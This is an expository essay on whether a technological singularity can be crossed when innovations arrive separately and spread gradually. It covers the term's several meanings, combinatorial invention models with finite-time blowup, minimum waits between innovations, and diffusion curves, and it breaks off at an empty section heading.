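# Can a technological singularity be crossed if change is gradual?

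## What a singularity is, and the argument that it cannot be crossed

A technological singularity is a point in the history of technology beyond which people living earlier could not foresee what would happen. The best-known version of the idea comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who expected machines more intelligent than people to cause a singularity. During 2026, several leading figures in the AI industry announced that the singularity had begun. Other writers have argued since at least 1998 that nobody can reach one. They argue that because inventions arrive one at a time and spread gradually, people can always see a little way ahead, so the point where their foresight ends recedes as they approach it.

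Suppose a mathematician follows the news in autumn 2026. In September she reads that OpenAI has an AI-generated proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force. A few weeks later, the company publishes 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model at once (Li, Gao et al., 2026, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*). In late November, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's Claude model releases a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Bauschard (2026) suggests in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* that the beginning of the singularity may look like that week.

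Each item astonishes her, but by the time it comes she can already imagine it. After September the Riemann hypothesis was an obvious thing to wonder about, and after November she wonders about the next famous problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that people who marvel that a machine can write a beautiful paragraph soon ask when it will write a beautiful novel. There is never a day when the mathematician finds the next invention unthinkable. Yet if someone had asked her in 2006 what machines would do in mathematics within twenty years, she would probably have listed none of this. This leaves open whether she has passed a singularity or there was never one to pass.

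### The senses of the word

People who agree on the facts may still answer differently, because they use "singularity" for different conditions, any one of which could be met without the others. In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), defined this as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, took the same remark to mean AI surpassing humans, and quoted an analyst, Brian Jackson, who thought the claim premature because AI systems were not yet setting their own goals or able to sustain themselves. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also said that the singularity was here, in a lecture at the October meeting of the International Monetary Fund that he printed in *Import AI 477* (2026),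 by which he meant progress so quick that humans find it hard to keep up.

Vinge's own sense of the term concerns foresight. In a 1983 essay quoted in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he compared the coming change to the "knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole, which nobody can see into. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He named four routes to it: computers that wake up, networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, were the first to feel the effect, when their most careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future".

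For Vinge, the wall is a consequence of superhuman intelligence. He called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" and thought that without it people would get only a glut of technical riches. When critics pressed him in 1998, he reduced the idea to two claims. Superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and once it exists, progress will be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The second claim is much milder than the claim that there is an opaque wall.

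An *intelligence explosion* is a process in which machines design better machines. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, in a passage that Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Ord makes explicit that this step can repeat, with the first system building a second and the second building a third. The definition of an intelligence explosion does not depend on what people can foresee. An explosion could follow a course that people had anticipated in some detail, and people could lose their foresight for reasons unrelated to machines redesigning themselves.

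*Accelerating change* is the sense associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. His "law of accelerating returns" holds roughly that each stage of an evolutionary process, biological or technological, supplies better methods for the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. As the process produces results, people put more resources into it, and the rate of exponential growth itself grows. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) similarly treats the singularity as the continuation of a rise in complexity that goes back to the start of evolution. It is hard to find a boundary in this account. But the senses overlap even here, since Quiroz-Gutierrez credits Kurzweil with the idea of an unmistakable break after which progress becomes impossible to predict, which sounds much more like Vinge's view.

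Finally there is the mathematical sense, in which some quantity goes to infinity at a definite date. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population, and Li and colleagues give its form as

N(t) ∝ 1 / (t* − t),

where N is the number of people and t* is a fixed date. Under this formula the population doubles every time the remaining time halves. The doublings therefore come faster and faster, and infinitely many of them fit in before t*. Growth of this kind is *hyperbolic*, whereas *exponential* growth has a doubling time that stays the same for ever and never reaches infinity at any date. A model that grows without limit as it nears t* has a *finite-time singularity* there. Von Foerster and his co-authors put t* at Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has gone by, and the world's population is still finite.

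Hardly anyone forecasts an actual infinity. Ord, who works with such models, is not sure that anybody in the field expects the real quantity to become infinite; they generally think the model will stop matching reality some time before t*. Vinge wrote in 1998 that he did not claim anything becomes infinite, and that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the name. He had liked "singularity" as a term for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to take over.

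The fullest inventory of meanings is that of Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, who found nine in the literature.

| Meaning | What happens |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
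| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces minds smarter than human ones |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict from present knowledge |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down |
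| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some domain becomes infinite in finite time |

Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. A possible exception is the physicist Frank Tipler, whose Omega Point theory puts an infinite amount of information at the end of a collapsing universe. Sandberg also complains that the word "singularity" has misled people into dismissing the whole subject as unphysical, because they assume it must involve a mathematical infinity. The nine meanings overlap, and even Vinge's 1993 essay mixes several. Most of the discussion is about accelerating change, the prediction horizon or the intelligence explosion. An Alignment Forum entry reports that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same division, into three schools.

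The argument that a singularity can never be crossed is about the prediction horizon. Even if it succeeds, it does not rule out most of the entries in the table. Technology could keep accelerating, machines could come to design their successors, and superhuman minds could appear, all while people could still foresee the coming year clearly. Someone who concludes from the argument that no intelligence explosion will happen has switched from one meaning of "singularity" to another.

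### Separate steps and near-continuous change

The argument relies on a contrast between change that happens in steps and change that looks smooth. Change is *discrete* if it consists of separate, countable steps, and *continuous* if it has no steps. Discrete change can look continuous when the steps are small. For example, in a town of 10,000 households, each household either has a mobile phone or doesn't, and it jumps from one state to the other when it buys its first. Each such purchase raises the share of households with a phone by only a hundredth of a percentage point, so a graph of the share over ten years looks like a smooth curve even though it consists entirely of jumps. Change of this kind can be called "near-continuous".

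The invention itself was more like a single event. Its *diffusion*, the spread of an innovation through a population after it first appears, takes years. During that time, most people hear of the invention, then see a neighbour with one, then buy one. By the time the phone has changed daily life in the town, everybody there has had a long time to observe it.

### The argument in five steps

The *gradualist argument* can now stand in full.

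1. Innovations arrive separately, one after another.
2. Each one spreads gradually, so the world that people live in changes almost continuously.
3. Under such change, people can always foresee the main possibilities a short time ahead.
4. A singularity is a boundary past which nobody can foresee anything.
5. So nobody ever reaches a singularity.

Steps 1 and 2 are about technology and society, and historical evidence bears on them directly. Step 3 is about what people know. It needs separate evidence because it does not follow from the first two steps, since a slow change can still baffle the people who live through it. Step 4 is a definition.

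The phrase "a short time ahead" in step 3 hides a choice that decides whether the argument works even on its own terms. Let the *foresight horizon*, h, be how far ahead in time people at a given date can foresee the main possibilities. Suppose that a singularity lies at some date S. People at an earlier date t cannot see past S, so their horizon is at most the time remaining:

h(t) ≤ S − t.

Two years before S, people can foresee at most two years ahead, and a month before S, at most a month. Suppose that people always have at least six months of foresight. Three months before S, they would see at least three months past it, which contradicts the definition, so no such S can exist. This argument depends on the fixed minimum of six months. If "a short time" means only "some time greater than zero", the contradiction disappears. For example, if foresight always covered half the time remaining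 before S, it would be greater than zero on every day before S but never reach past it, so S could still exist. A gradualist therefore needs the stronger reading of step 3, in which foresight never falls below a fixed minimum.

### Where the argument comes from

No single author seems to have set out all five steps. The parts come largely from a discussion in 1998 and an essay of 2006. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, hoping for a more focused debate than the subject usually received. Thirteen of them did, Vinge replied, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join in on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. Sandberg, one of the thirteen, brought up the diffusion of technology. The gradualist conclusion came from the open debate. On 16 September Michael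 Lorrey (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, compared a singularity to a horizon, the limit of what a person can see of the future. He said that it is always in the future and that nobody will ever reach it. He thought that approaching the singularity would amplify people's intelligence, and with it their power to imagine further possibilities. His argument did not rely on slow diffusion.

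In a message that Hanson forwarded three days after Lorrey's, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge on "horizon" v "singularity"*, agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon, but he still preferred "singularity". "Horizon" reminded him of past technological horizons, which the flexible human mind had coped with, and he expected a change more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. "Horizon" also suggests that the traveller stays the same person throughout. Vinge gave the example of a four-cell embryo that becomes a child. The change is so large that a receding horizon seems the wrong picture of it, even though one could say that the embryo has merely been enhanced. If he is right, the "nobody" in step 5 needs some care, because the one who arrives may not be the same person who set out.

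Hanson invited the technology writer Kevin Kelly to comment, but Kelly was not among the thirteen who did. In 2006 he published *The Singularity Is Always Near* on his blog, The Technium, and he has lately reposted it with a preface in which he calls the singularity "an ongoing illusion". Part of his case rests on the shape of exponential curves, but the part relevant to the five steps is about experience. Kelly argues that people living through great transitions cannot perceive them, and he imagines a caveman at the campfire trying to persuade his friends that they have begun to talk. Language developed continuously, so nobody was ever in a position to announce it. Kelly likewise describes the singularity as "a traveling mirage that moves along with us".

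### Where the argument may fail

A premise of the argument may be false. Step 3 looks the weakest, and Vinge rejected it in advance. He expected the decisive event to surprise perhaps even the researchers who caused it, and he could offer only analogies for what might come "a month or two (or a day or two) after that". Step 2 describes the public, most of whom meet a technology long after its makers do. If a laboratory's newest system can do things that nobody outside has heard of, the slow spread of last year's systems gives the public little warning. Step 4 may define a singularity too strictly. In 1998 Vinge made the milder claim that progress would become *less* understandable, which could easily be true even if people dimly foresaw a few things.

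The conclusion may also fail to follow, even if every premise is true. Altman accepts something very close to the first three steps. He writes that wonders become routine, that living through the change will probably feel "impressive but manageable", and that the singularity "happens bit by bit". Yet his essay opens with "We are past the event horizon". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return, and a traveller falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special when crossing it. So two people can agree about how the change feels from day to day and still disagree about whether anyone has crossed a threshold.

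They differ over whose foresight counts. A *moving observer* lives through the change and keeps learning, as the mathematician does with each month's news. A *fixed observer* has only the knowledge they had at a stated date, like the mathematician's younger self in 2006. The gradualist argument concerns moving observers, while the definition of a singularity refers to people living before it, which suggests fixed ones. The gradualists' own texts contain the distinction. Lorrey remarks that to people with much less technology, he and his fellow list members are already beyond the event horizon, and Kelly says the coming shift is real but invisible until it is over.

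If everyone's foresight horizon is always exactly one year, the mathematician can see as far as 2007 in 2006 and as far as 2008 in 2007, so she always has a year of warning. Yet by 2026 she is living nineteen years beyond the limit of what she could foresee in 2006.

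## Whether separate innovations can add up to a finite-time singularity

The first step of the gradualist argument is that innovations arrive separately, one after another. The argument does not conclude from this that technology could never reach the infinity of a finite-time singularity. That conclusion can seem to follow because each innovation adds only one to the total, so the total after any given innovation is finite.

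Separate innovations can add up to a finite-time singularity, where their number passes every finite value before some definite date, but only if the waits between them shrink fast enough. Suppose the first innovation takes six months, the next takes three, and each wait after that is half as long as the one before. All these waits add up to one year, so infinitely many innovations arrive before the year ends.

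### New things made from old ones

The waits between inventions might shrink because inventions are ingredients for further inventions. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman calls whatever could come next, given what already exists, "the adjacent possible". *Biocosmology* (2022), which he co-wrote, applies the idea to living things. In technology, the invention of rockets made it possible to try to build a space shuttle, among many other things.

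The TAP equation (the letters stand for "theory of the adjacent possible") turns this idea into a count. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, wrote it in this form:

M(t + 1) = M(t) + P × [α(1) × C(M, 1) + α(2) × C(M, 2) + α(3) × C(M, 3) + …]

- M(t), or M for short, is the number of different kinds of goods at time step t.
- C(M, i) is the number of ways to pick i goods out of M. With ten goods there are 10 ways to pick one, 45 ways to pick two and 120 ways to pick three.
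- P × α(i) is the probability that a particular pick of i goods leads to a worthwhile new good during one time step. P sets the general level, and α(i) usually falls as i rises, since it is harder to make something useful out of many goods than out of few.

Picking one good represents a modification, such as a better hand axe. Picking two represents a combination, such as the aeroplane, which joined the glider to the internal combustion engine. In practice, Koppl and colleagues ignored combinations of more than four goods.

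They wanted to explain the Industrial Revolution. Starting with 50 or 88 kinds of goods in AD 1 and setting P at about 0.0006, they got a curve for world output that stays almost flat for many centuries and then turns sharply upwards. They concluded that the take-off needed no special cause, such as English institutions or Protestant religion, because people who keep tinkering will eventually cause one. The fit is weak evidence for this, since they chose the parameters to match the historical figures and many other formulas can produce a curve with one sharp bend. But the equation does provide a specific mechanism by which innovation could speed itself up.

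Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, work out what happens if time flows continuously instead of going forward in steps. The simplest case is the one where every combination, large or small, has the same chance of success. Let a be the rate per year at which any one combination produces something new. M items can form 2^M − 1 different combinations, and when M is large the 1 hardly matters, so

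dM/dt = a × 2^M.

Divide both sides by 2^M and integrate from time zero, when there are M₀ items:

a × t = (2^(−M₀) − 2^(−M)) / ln 2,

where ln 2 is about 0.693. As M grows, 2^(−M) shrinks towards zero, so the right-hand side can never exceed 2^(−M₀) / ln 2. This means that M passes every finite number before the date

t* = 2^(−M₀) / (a × ln 2).

If each combination succeeds at a rate of once per 10,000 years, t* is about 14 years away with ten items and 7 years away with eleven. Each extra item doubles the number of combinations, which halves the time remaining. The intervals between new items also halve, so infinitely many of them add up to a finite time.

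### What fixed time steps do

The original equation, which advances in separate time steps, never reaches infinity. In *The TAP equation*, Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023) work through an extreme case in which every combination of two or more items succeeds at every step. Two items become 3, then 7, then 127, and then about 10^38. The next number is 2 multiplied by itself about 10^38 times. The totals soon exceed the number of things people could ever make, but they remain finite at every step.

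Cortês and colleagues explain that the continuous and stepped versions start to behave differently once the doubling time becomes shorter than a time step. Suppose each step is a year. In the continuous version, somebody can use January's invention to make another in February, and someone else can build on both in March. In the stepped version, nobody can use an invention until the year after it is made. This delay keeps the total finite.

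The continuous and stepped versions of the TAP process are easy to confuse. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022), for example, says that the process "has a pole", a point at which it becomes infinite, but only the continuous version has one.

Bellina and colleagues conclude from the difference that people should be wary of singularities in general. They hold that real systems are discrete and finite, and that the singularity appears only when a modeller replaces a discrete model with a continuous one. Their example is a list of 27 "canonical milestones", from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet, with shrinking gaps between entries. A continuous curve fitted to the list becomes infinite in about 2058, give or take 18 years. Their discrete version puts the next milestone in about 2045 and the one after it in about 2065, past the supposed singularity. They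 call the second forecast purely speculative, but think it shows that the concept of a singularity does not apply to the discrete model.

The illustration does not support such a strong conclusion. Each step in this calculation lasts as long as the wait for the next milestone. In Bellina and colleagues' procedure, every milestone raises the rate by about 51%, so each wait is about two-thirds as long as the one before. If the calculation is continued, the waits after 2015 are roughly 30, 20, 13 and 9 years, and so on. They add up to about 88 years, so infinitely many milestones would arrive by about 2103. The discrete calculation therefore postpones the singularity, whereas a fixed time step would have removed it.

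### Items that can arrive at any moment

Inventors need not work in fixed time steps. In *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019) modelled inventions as separate items that can arrive at any time. The number of items is always a whole number and rises by one with each new item. The waits between new items are random and tend to get shorter as the number of possible combinations grows.

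Let λ(n) be the average rate at which new items appear when there are n of them. The average wait for the next item is then 1/λ(n). To get the expected time T until the number of items becomes infinite, Steel and colleagues add up all the average waits, starting from the initial number M₀:

E[T] = 1/λ(M₀) + 1/λ(M₀ + 1) + 1/λ(M₀ + 2) + …

They prove that if combinations of two or more items can succeed in a *pure-birth* process, where items appear but never disappear, this sum is finite and the process explodes in finite time with probability 1.

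The worked example starts with 10 items, sets P to 1, and has a combination of i items succeed at the rate α^i, with α = 0.01. The binomial theorem then gives λ(n) = 1.01^n − 1. The expected time to the explosion is 241.73 time units, with a standard deviation of 12.26. Most of that time passes while new items are still rare, and about half of it has passed by the time there are 36 items. The average wait for the next item falls from 9.6 units at the start to 0.6 with 100 items and about 0.00005 with 1,000.

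The same test applies to other processes in which random waits follow one another independently. Li and colleagues prove that an explosion is certain if the sum of the average waits is finite and impossible if it is infinite. So whether an explosion occurs depends on how quickly the rate of innovation rises with the number of items, whether or not the items are countable.

These results do not conflict with the finite values that Bellina and colleagues found, because Bellina and colleagues made time discrete, while Steel and colleagues made the items discrete and let time run continuously. Steel and colleagues also used fixed time steps in their computer simulations, because these run faster. A simulation with fixed steps cannot reach infinity, so they chose 5,000 items to stand in for it. The simulations reached 5,000 after about 250 units of time on average, close to the theoretical date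 of the explosion.

Continuous time is the more natural assumption for actual inventions. Bellina and colleagues take the continuous limit because, they say, time is continuous in most real situations. The gradualist's first step, which is only about items, is probably true but doesn't rule out a finite-time singularity. To do that, a gradualist would need to show that the waits between innovations add up to an infinite time, perhaps because innovation doesn't speed up enough or because some delay can't shrink below a certain length.

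### Two histories that begin with one item

Whether separate innovations add up to a finite-time singularity depends on how quickly the waits between them shrink. If we start with one item, and each item leads to one new item a year on average without combining with others, then n items produce new ones at a rate of n a year. The average waits are 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on. They shrink towards zero, but their sum, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows slowly without limit. Reaching a million items takes an expected 14.4 years, and each doubling after that takes about 0.7 years. This growth is exponential, so the number of items remains finite at any finite time.

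Now let pairs count as well. Suppose that every single item and every pair of items leads to two new items a year on average. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the total rate is 2n + n(n − 1), which is n(n + 1) a year. The average waits are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and each can be written as a difference:

1/(n(n + 1)) = 1/n − 1/(n + 1).

The sum is therefore (1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + …, in which everything cancels except the first 1. The expected time for infinitely many items to arrive is one year. The millionth arrives, on average, about half a minute before the end.

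The single year is an average. The real date could easily be several months earlier or later, mainly because the first wait is long and random, but such a date is certain to exist. Combinations of just two items are enough to produce it, so the enormous number of large combinations in the TAP equation is not essential.

### What patents show, and what happens to old inventions

Patents are a natural place to look for such an explosion, because people usually make new inventions out of existing ones and the patent office keeps count. Bellina and colleagues studied United States patents from 1800 to 2020. After rapid growth until about 1860, the number of patents grew exponentially, with no sign of hyperbolic growth.

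They explain this with the same combinatorial model. The patent office gives every patent a set of codes for the technologies it uses, and Bellina and colleagues treat a patent as a combination of codes. Until 1980 the number of codes rose roughly linearly. The number of combinations rises exponentially with the number of codes, and so does the number of patents. By 2020 there were 160,586 codes, and the model gives about 821 new patents for each further code. A singularity would require new patents to make new codes arrive faster, which doesn't happen in this model.

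However, a century of exponential growth does not prove that an explosion will never come. Cortês and colleagues tried a version of the TAP equation in which new items come mostly from modifying single items, and combinations very rarely succeed. The total grows by 1% a step for about 200 steps and looks like an ordinary exponential. Then combinations become the main source of new items, and the total shoots upwards. The researchers point out that the exponential stretch shows almost no sign of the coming change.

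Growth may also be slower because old inventions drop out of use. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016), in *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, ask how quickly this must happen to prevent a singularity. If inventions never drop out of use and inventors combine them in pairs, the rate of invention is proportional to N², where N is the number of inventions so far, and growth is hyperbolic. Solé and colleagues then let the chance of reusing an invention fall with its age, measured by the number of later inventions rather than in years.

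Suppose first that the chance of reuse falls slowly, in proportion to age^(−γ), where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A few very old inventions remain useful, and the usable stock grows in proportion to N^(1−γ). If each new invention combines k old ones, the rate of invention is proportional to N^(k(1−γ)). A singularity occurs only if that exponent is greater than 1, which means that

k > 1/(1 − γ).

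Inventions made from pairs produce a singularity only if γ is less than one half. If γ is 0.6, pairs no longer produce one, but combinations of three still do.

If the chance of reuse falls exponentially with age, however, the usable stock eventually stops growing. With the values that Solé and colleagues use in their main illustration, inventors never have more than the equivalent of about half a million usable inventions, however many exist. The total number of inventions seems to grow hyperbolically at first, but later grows linearly. Solé and colleagues call the growing mass of obsolete inventions a "black hole" because nothing in it contributes to new inventions any more.

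This result depends critically on how Solé and colleagues measure age. In their model, faster invention makes old inventions obsolete faster, so losses speed up along with invention. Steel and colleagues also let items disappear, but each item has a constant chance of about 1% of vanishing per unit of time. Seven of their ten simulated histories still exploded, and three died out. Losses at a constant rate can wipe out a small collection early on, but they cannot stop an explosion that is well under way, because hardly anything vanishes in the short time between one new item and the next.

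Real technology seems to include both patterns. A new processor can make last year's model obsolete, but engineers still use screws after centuries. Solé and colleagues say they aimed to understand the possible scenarios more than to fit data, so their work shows that ageing could prevent a singularity, but not whether it does.

### A shortest possible wait

Even if combinations keep multiplying and old inventions remain useful, the waits between innovations may not be able to shrink forever. To see the effect of a limit, we can add a one-day minimum wait to the earlier process with a rate of n(n + 1) a year. To keep the arithmetic simple, we set each wait to its average, or to one day if the average is shorter.

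The rate begins at 2 innovations a year. The average wait is still slightly more than a day with 18 items, but would be slightly less than a day with 19, a total reached after about 346 days. From then on, the one-day minimum applies and the rate stays at 365 a year. The table compares the times needed to reach various totals.

| Number of items | n a year | n(n + 1) a year | n(n + 1) a year, with a one-day minimum |
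|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 years | 0.9 years | 0.9 years |
| 100 | 5.2 years | 0.99 years | 1.2 years |
| 1,000 | 7.5 years | 0.999 years | 3.6 years |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 years | 0.999999 years | about 2,741 years |
| Infinitely many | never | 1 year | never |

The minimum wait removes the singularity. But for most of the first year the process follows almost the same course as the one that reaches a singularity, and by the end of that year innovations are arriving more than 180 times as fast as at the beginning. Someone living through it would find it hard to guess from the earlier figures that the rate was about to level off.

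Ord considers what would set such a minimum in practice for AI systems that help to build better AI systems. He calls the time needed to go once round this loop the *generation time*, and shows that there can be a singularity only if the generation times shrink so fast that their sum is finite. He calls this the "Zeno condition", after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps. The condition fails if there is any fixed minimum generation time. It also fails for generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, however much each round improves the system.

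One of Ord's examples comes from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined computers taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the computers then do the research twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. After four years the speed is infinite. Ord's practical objection is that a new generation of chips takes a certain time to produce, however quickly it is designed.

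Ord thinks the loops differ greatly in length. Developing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, could take decades. Improving pretraining, the long first stage when a model learns from large amounts of data, takes months. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work, in seconds. Ord doubts that the fast loops get round the problem, because he expects them to run out of improvements quickly. A system that repeatedly rewrites its scaffold still has the same model inside it.

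Experiments add another delay, since even a perfect reasoner would have to learn some facts by trying things. Checking results also takes time. Li and colleagues mention that three of OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts had to be taken down a day after their release because of a sign error. They distinguish producing a possible result from validating, understanding and using it, and only a result that somebody uses can speed up later work.

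Money and materials may also limit growth. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) gives conditions for a finite-time singularity that depend on how fast chip factories, electricity supply and data connections can expand. In its model, capital grows at most exponentially if investors lend only up to a fixed multiple of a company's capital and always charge for the loan. Like a minimum wait, this limit on growth can prevent a finite-time singularity.

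The one-day minimum in the example is stricter than anything these causes are likely to produce, because it applies to every pair of successive innovations anywhere. Many people and machines work in parallel, and a laboratory can publish hundreds of results on the same day. More plausibly, each round of building on earlier results takes some minimum time, with no limit on the number of results per round. This still rules out a singularity, but it allows far more growth. The stepped TAP equation, which went from 127 items to about 10^38 in a single step, has this kind of minimum.

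Li and colleagues model growth when an improvement in AI software helps research only after a fixed deployment time. In their model, any delay, however short, prevents a singularity. With a delay of three months and the values they use for illustration, the *logarithm* of software capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. If capability had already risen a thousandfold, it would have risen a millionfold about six months later, and a trillionfold about six months after that. They don't present these figures as a forecast, and real software would presumably run into other limits long before then. But the calculation shows that ruling out a singularity does little to limit how fast growth could be.

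Ord expects something less extreme. He thinks AI progress might speed up as machines take over more of the research, settle into a faster exponential once the generation time cannot fall any further, then level off as the systems approach some limit of capability. He adds that a constant speed-up could be dangerous on its own. If AI only made research ten times as fast, each year would bring progress that would otherwise take a decade.

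A minimum wait between innovations can also supply the fixed minimum of foresight that the gradualist argument needs. Suppose that people can always foresee the next ten innovations. At a rate of n(n + 1) a year with no minimum wait, those ten take about eleven months at the start, about eight hours once there are 100 items, and less and less after that. With the one-day minimum, they always take at least ten days, although that is very little time to prepare for anything.

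## How separate innovations become gradual change as they spread

Even if innovations arrived every few hours, daily life would not have to change that often. Most people encounter an innovation long after its inventor does, and they encounter it at different times. The second step of the gradualist argument relies on this.

A series of separate steps can look smooth partly because the steps spread slowly, and partly because most of them are small and there are a great many.

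### Adding up many small steps

An economy with enough small improvements will seem to advance steadily. Suppose inventors make an average of 100 small improvements a year, at random times and independently of one another. A count of independent random events typically varies by the square root of the expected number, so the total in a given year will usually be within about 10, or 10%, of the average. With 10,000 improvements a year, the typical variation is 100, or only 1%.

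*A Schumpeterian Microfoundation of the Geometric Brownian Motion of Firm Size* (Haruyama, 2024) proves that separate innovations can add up to continuous change in a company's size. In the model, a company gains products when its research succeeds and loses them when rivals' research succeeds, and these successes happen at random moments in many sectors. As the number of sectors grows without limit, the company's size comes to follow a geometric Brownian motion, a random path that fluctuates constantly but never jumps. The proof requires each sector's contribution to stay within a fixed bound, so that no single success can dominate the total. Nobody can predict the next random movement of such a path from its past, so even continuous change can be hard to foresee.

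Real innovations may not stay within such a bound. Silverberg and Verspagen (2002), in *A Percolation Model of Innovation in Complex Technology*, write that most innovations matter little and a few matter enormously. They simulated inventors who search for new technologies close to the best existing ones. With some settings, the sizes of the largest innovations resembled a Pareto distribution with infinite variance. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that an innovation is larger than x is proportional to x^(−a), and the variance is infinite if a is 2 or less.

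Averaging works badly in that case. If a is 1.5, for example, the relative variation in the total of n innovations shrinks like 1/n^(1/3) instead of 1/n^(1/2). To make the total ten times smoother, an economy would need 1,000 times as many innovations, compared with 100 times if the variance were finite. With other settings, Silverberg and Verspagen found that a lognormal distribution fitted better. It also has a long tail, but its variance is finite, so enough small steps will average out in the usual way.

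The historical record is too rough to rule out either abrupt or gradual change. *Long Waves* (Silverberg, 2003), a review of research on long economic cycles, contrasts relatively smooth patent counts with the "extreme jumpiness and lumpiness" of radical innovations. Radical innovations are hard to count because researchers mostly rely on experts to choose them and often disagree about the dates. As far as the lists can be trusted, such innovations have become between 0.5 and 1 percent more frequent each year, and they cluster more than independent events would. But *Breaking the waves*, a statistical study of the same question, supports only the weakest form of clustering, in which the counts vary more than chance predicts. Silverberg reports no sign that the clusters come at regular intervals or that one innovation sets off the next.

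The averaging of small steps probably explains why the number of patents or the output of a large economy rises fairly smoothly. But it doesn't explain why something as large as the car or the internet would change life gradually, so the gradualist also needs diffusion.

### The S-shaped curve

A graph of the share of people who have adopted an innovation usually looks like a stretched letter S. It rises slowly while few people have heard of the innovation, steepens as they copy one another, and flattens when hardly anyone is left to adopt it. The simplest formula for such a curve is the *logistic*:

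F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

- F(t) is the share of people who have adopted the innovation by time t, measured in years.
- m is the midpoint, when half of them have it.
- r sets how fast it spreads.
- e is the constant 2.718…

The curve has this shape because adoption depends on two groups. Only those who already have the innovation can show it to others, and only those who lack it can still adopt it. If the rate of adoption is proportional to the size of both groups, then

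dF/dt = r × F × (1 − F),

and the logistic formula is the solution. The rate is highest when F is one half, where it equals r/4.

Suppose an innovation takes ten years to go from 10% of people to 90%. The formula gives 10% when r(m − t) = ln 9, or about 2.197, and 90% the same distance after the midpoint. The ten years therefore equal 2 × 2.197 / r, so r is about 0.44. Adoption is fastest at the midpoint, where the slope is r/4, or about 11% of the population a year. Even in the busiest year, only about 1,100 households in the town of 10,000 described earlier would buy their first mobile phone, or about three a day.

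The median adopter, at the midpoint of the same curve, adopts about ten and a half years after the first 1% of people and five years after the first 10%. This delay is the most attractive part of the gradualist argument because it seems to give warning.

Diffusion also delays an innovation's effect on the economy. Silverberg notes that a technology spreading along a logistic curve has its greatest impact halfway through its spread. In 1993, he and Lehnert found that innovation in a given year had essentially no correlation with productivity growth that year, but was a good predictor of growth 20 to 30 years later. Infrastructure such as transport and energy systems often takes around 50 years to spread, though many other technologies take much less.

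### Smooth change can still be fast

Diffusion delays and smooths change, but in the long run it doesn't reduce the amount of change that people face each year. Life can therefore change quickly even if every innovation takes ten years to spread. Suppose that a new innovation appears every month and each takes ten years to go from 10% to 90% adoption. At any time, about 120 innovations are within that range, all at different stages. Although each spreads slowly, the average person adopts 12 innovations a year, which is the same as the rate of invention.

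The delay also becomes more serious as invention speeds up. The median adopter, who is five years behind the first tenth of adopters, is 5 innovations behind if one appears each year and 60 behind if one appears each month. At the monthly rate, someone who watches the earliest users still has five years of warning about each innovation, but has 60 to watch at once, and some of them may matter only in combination.

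Faster diffusion would narrow the gap between most people and the frontier. If innovations arrive once a month, each would have to spread twelve times as fast to bring the gap back down to 5 innovations, going from 10% to 90% of people in ten months. But then up to 11% of the population would adopt it in a single month. The gradualist wants innovations to spread slowly enough for change to be smooth but quickly enough for people to stay near the frontier. Both are possible when invention is slow, but when it is fast enough, most people either fall far behind as innovations spread smoothly or keep up by living through abrupt change.

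### How large single steps have been

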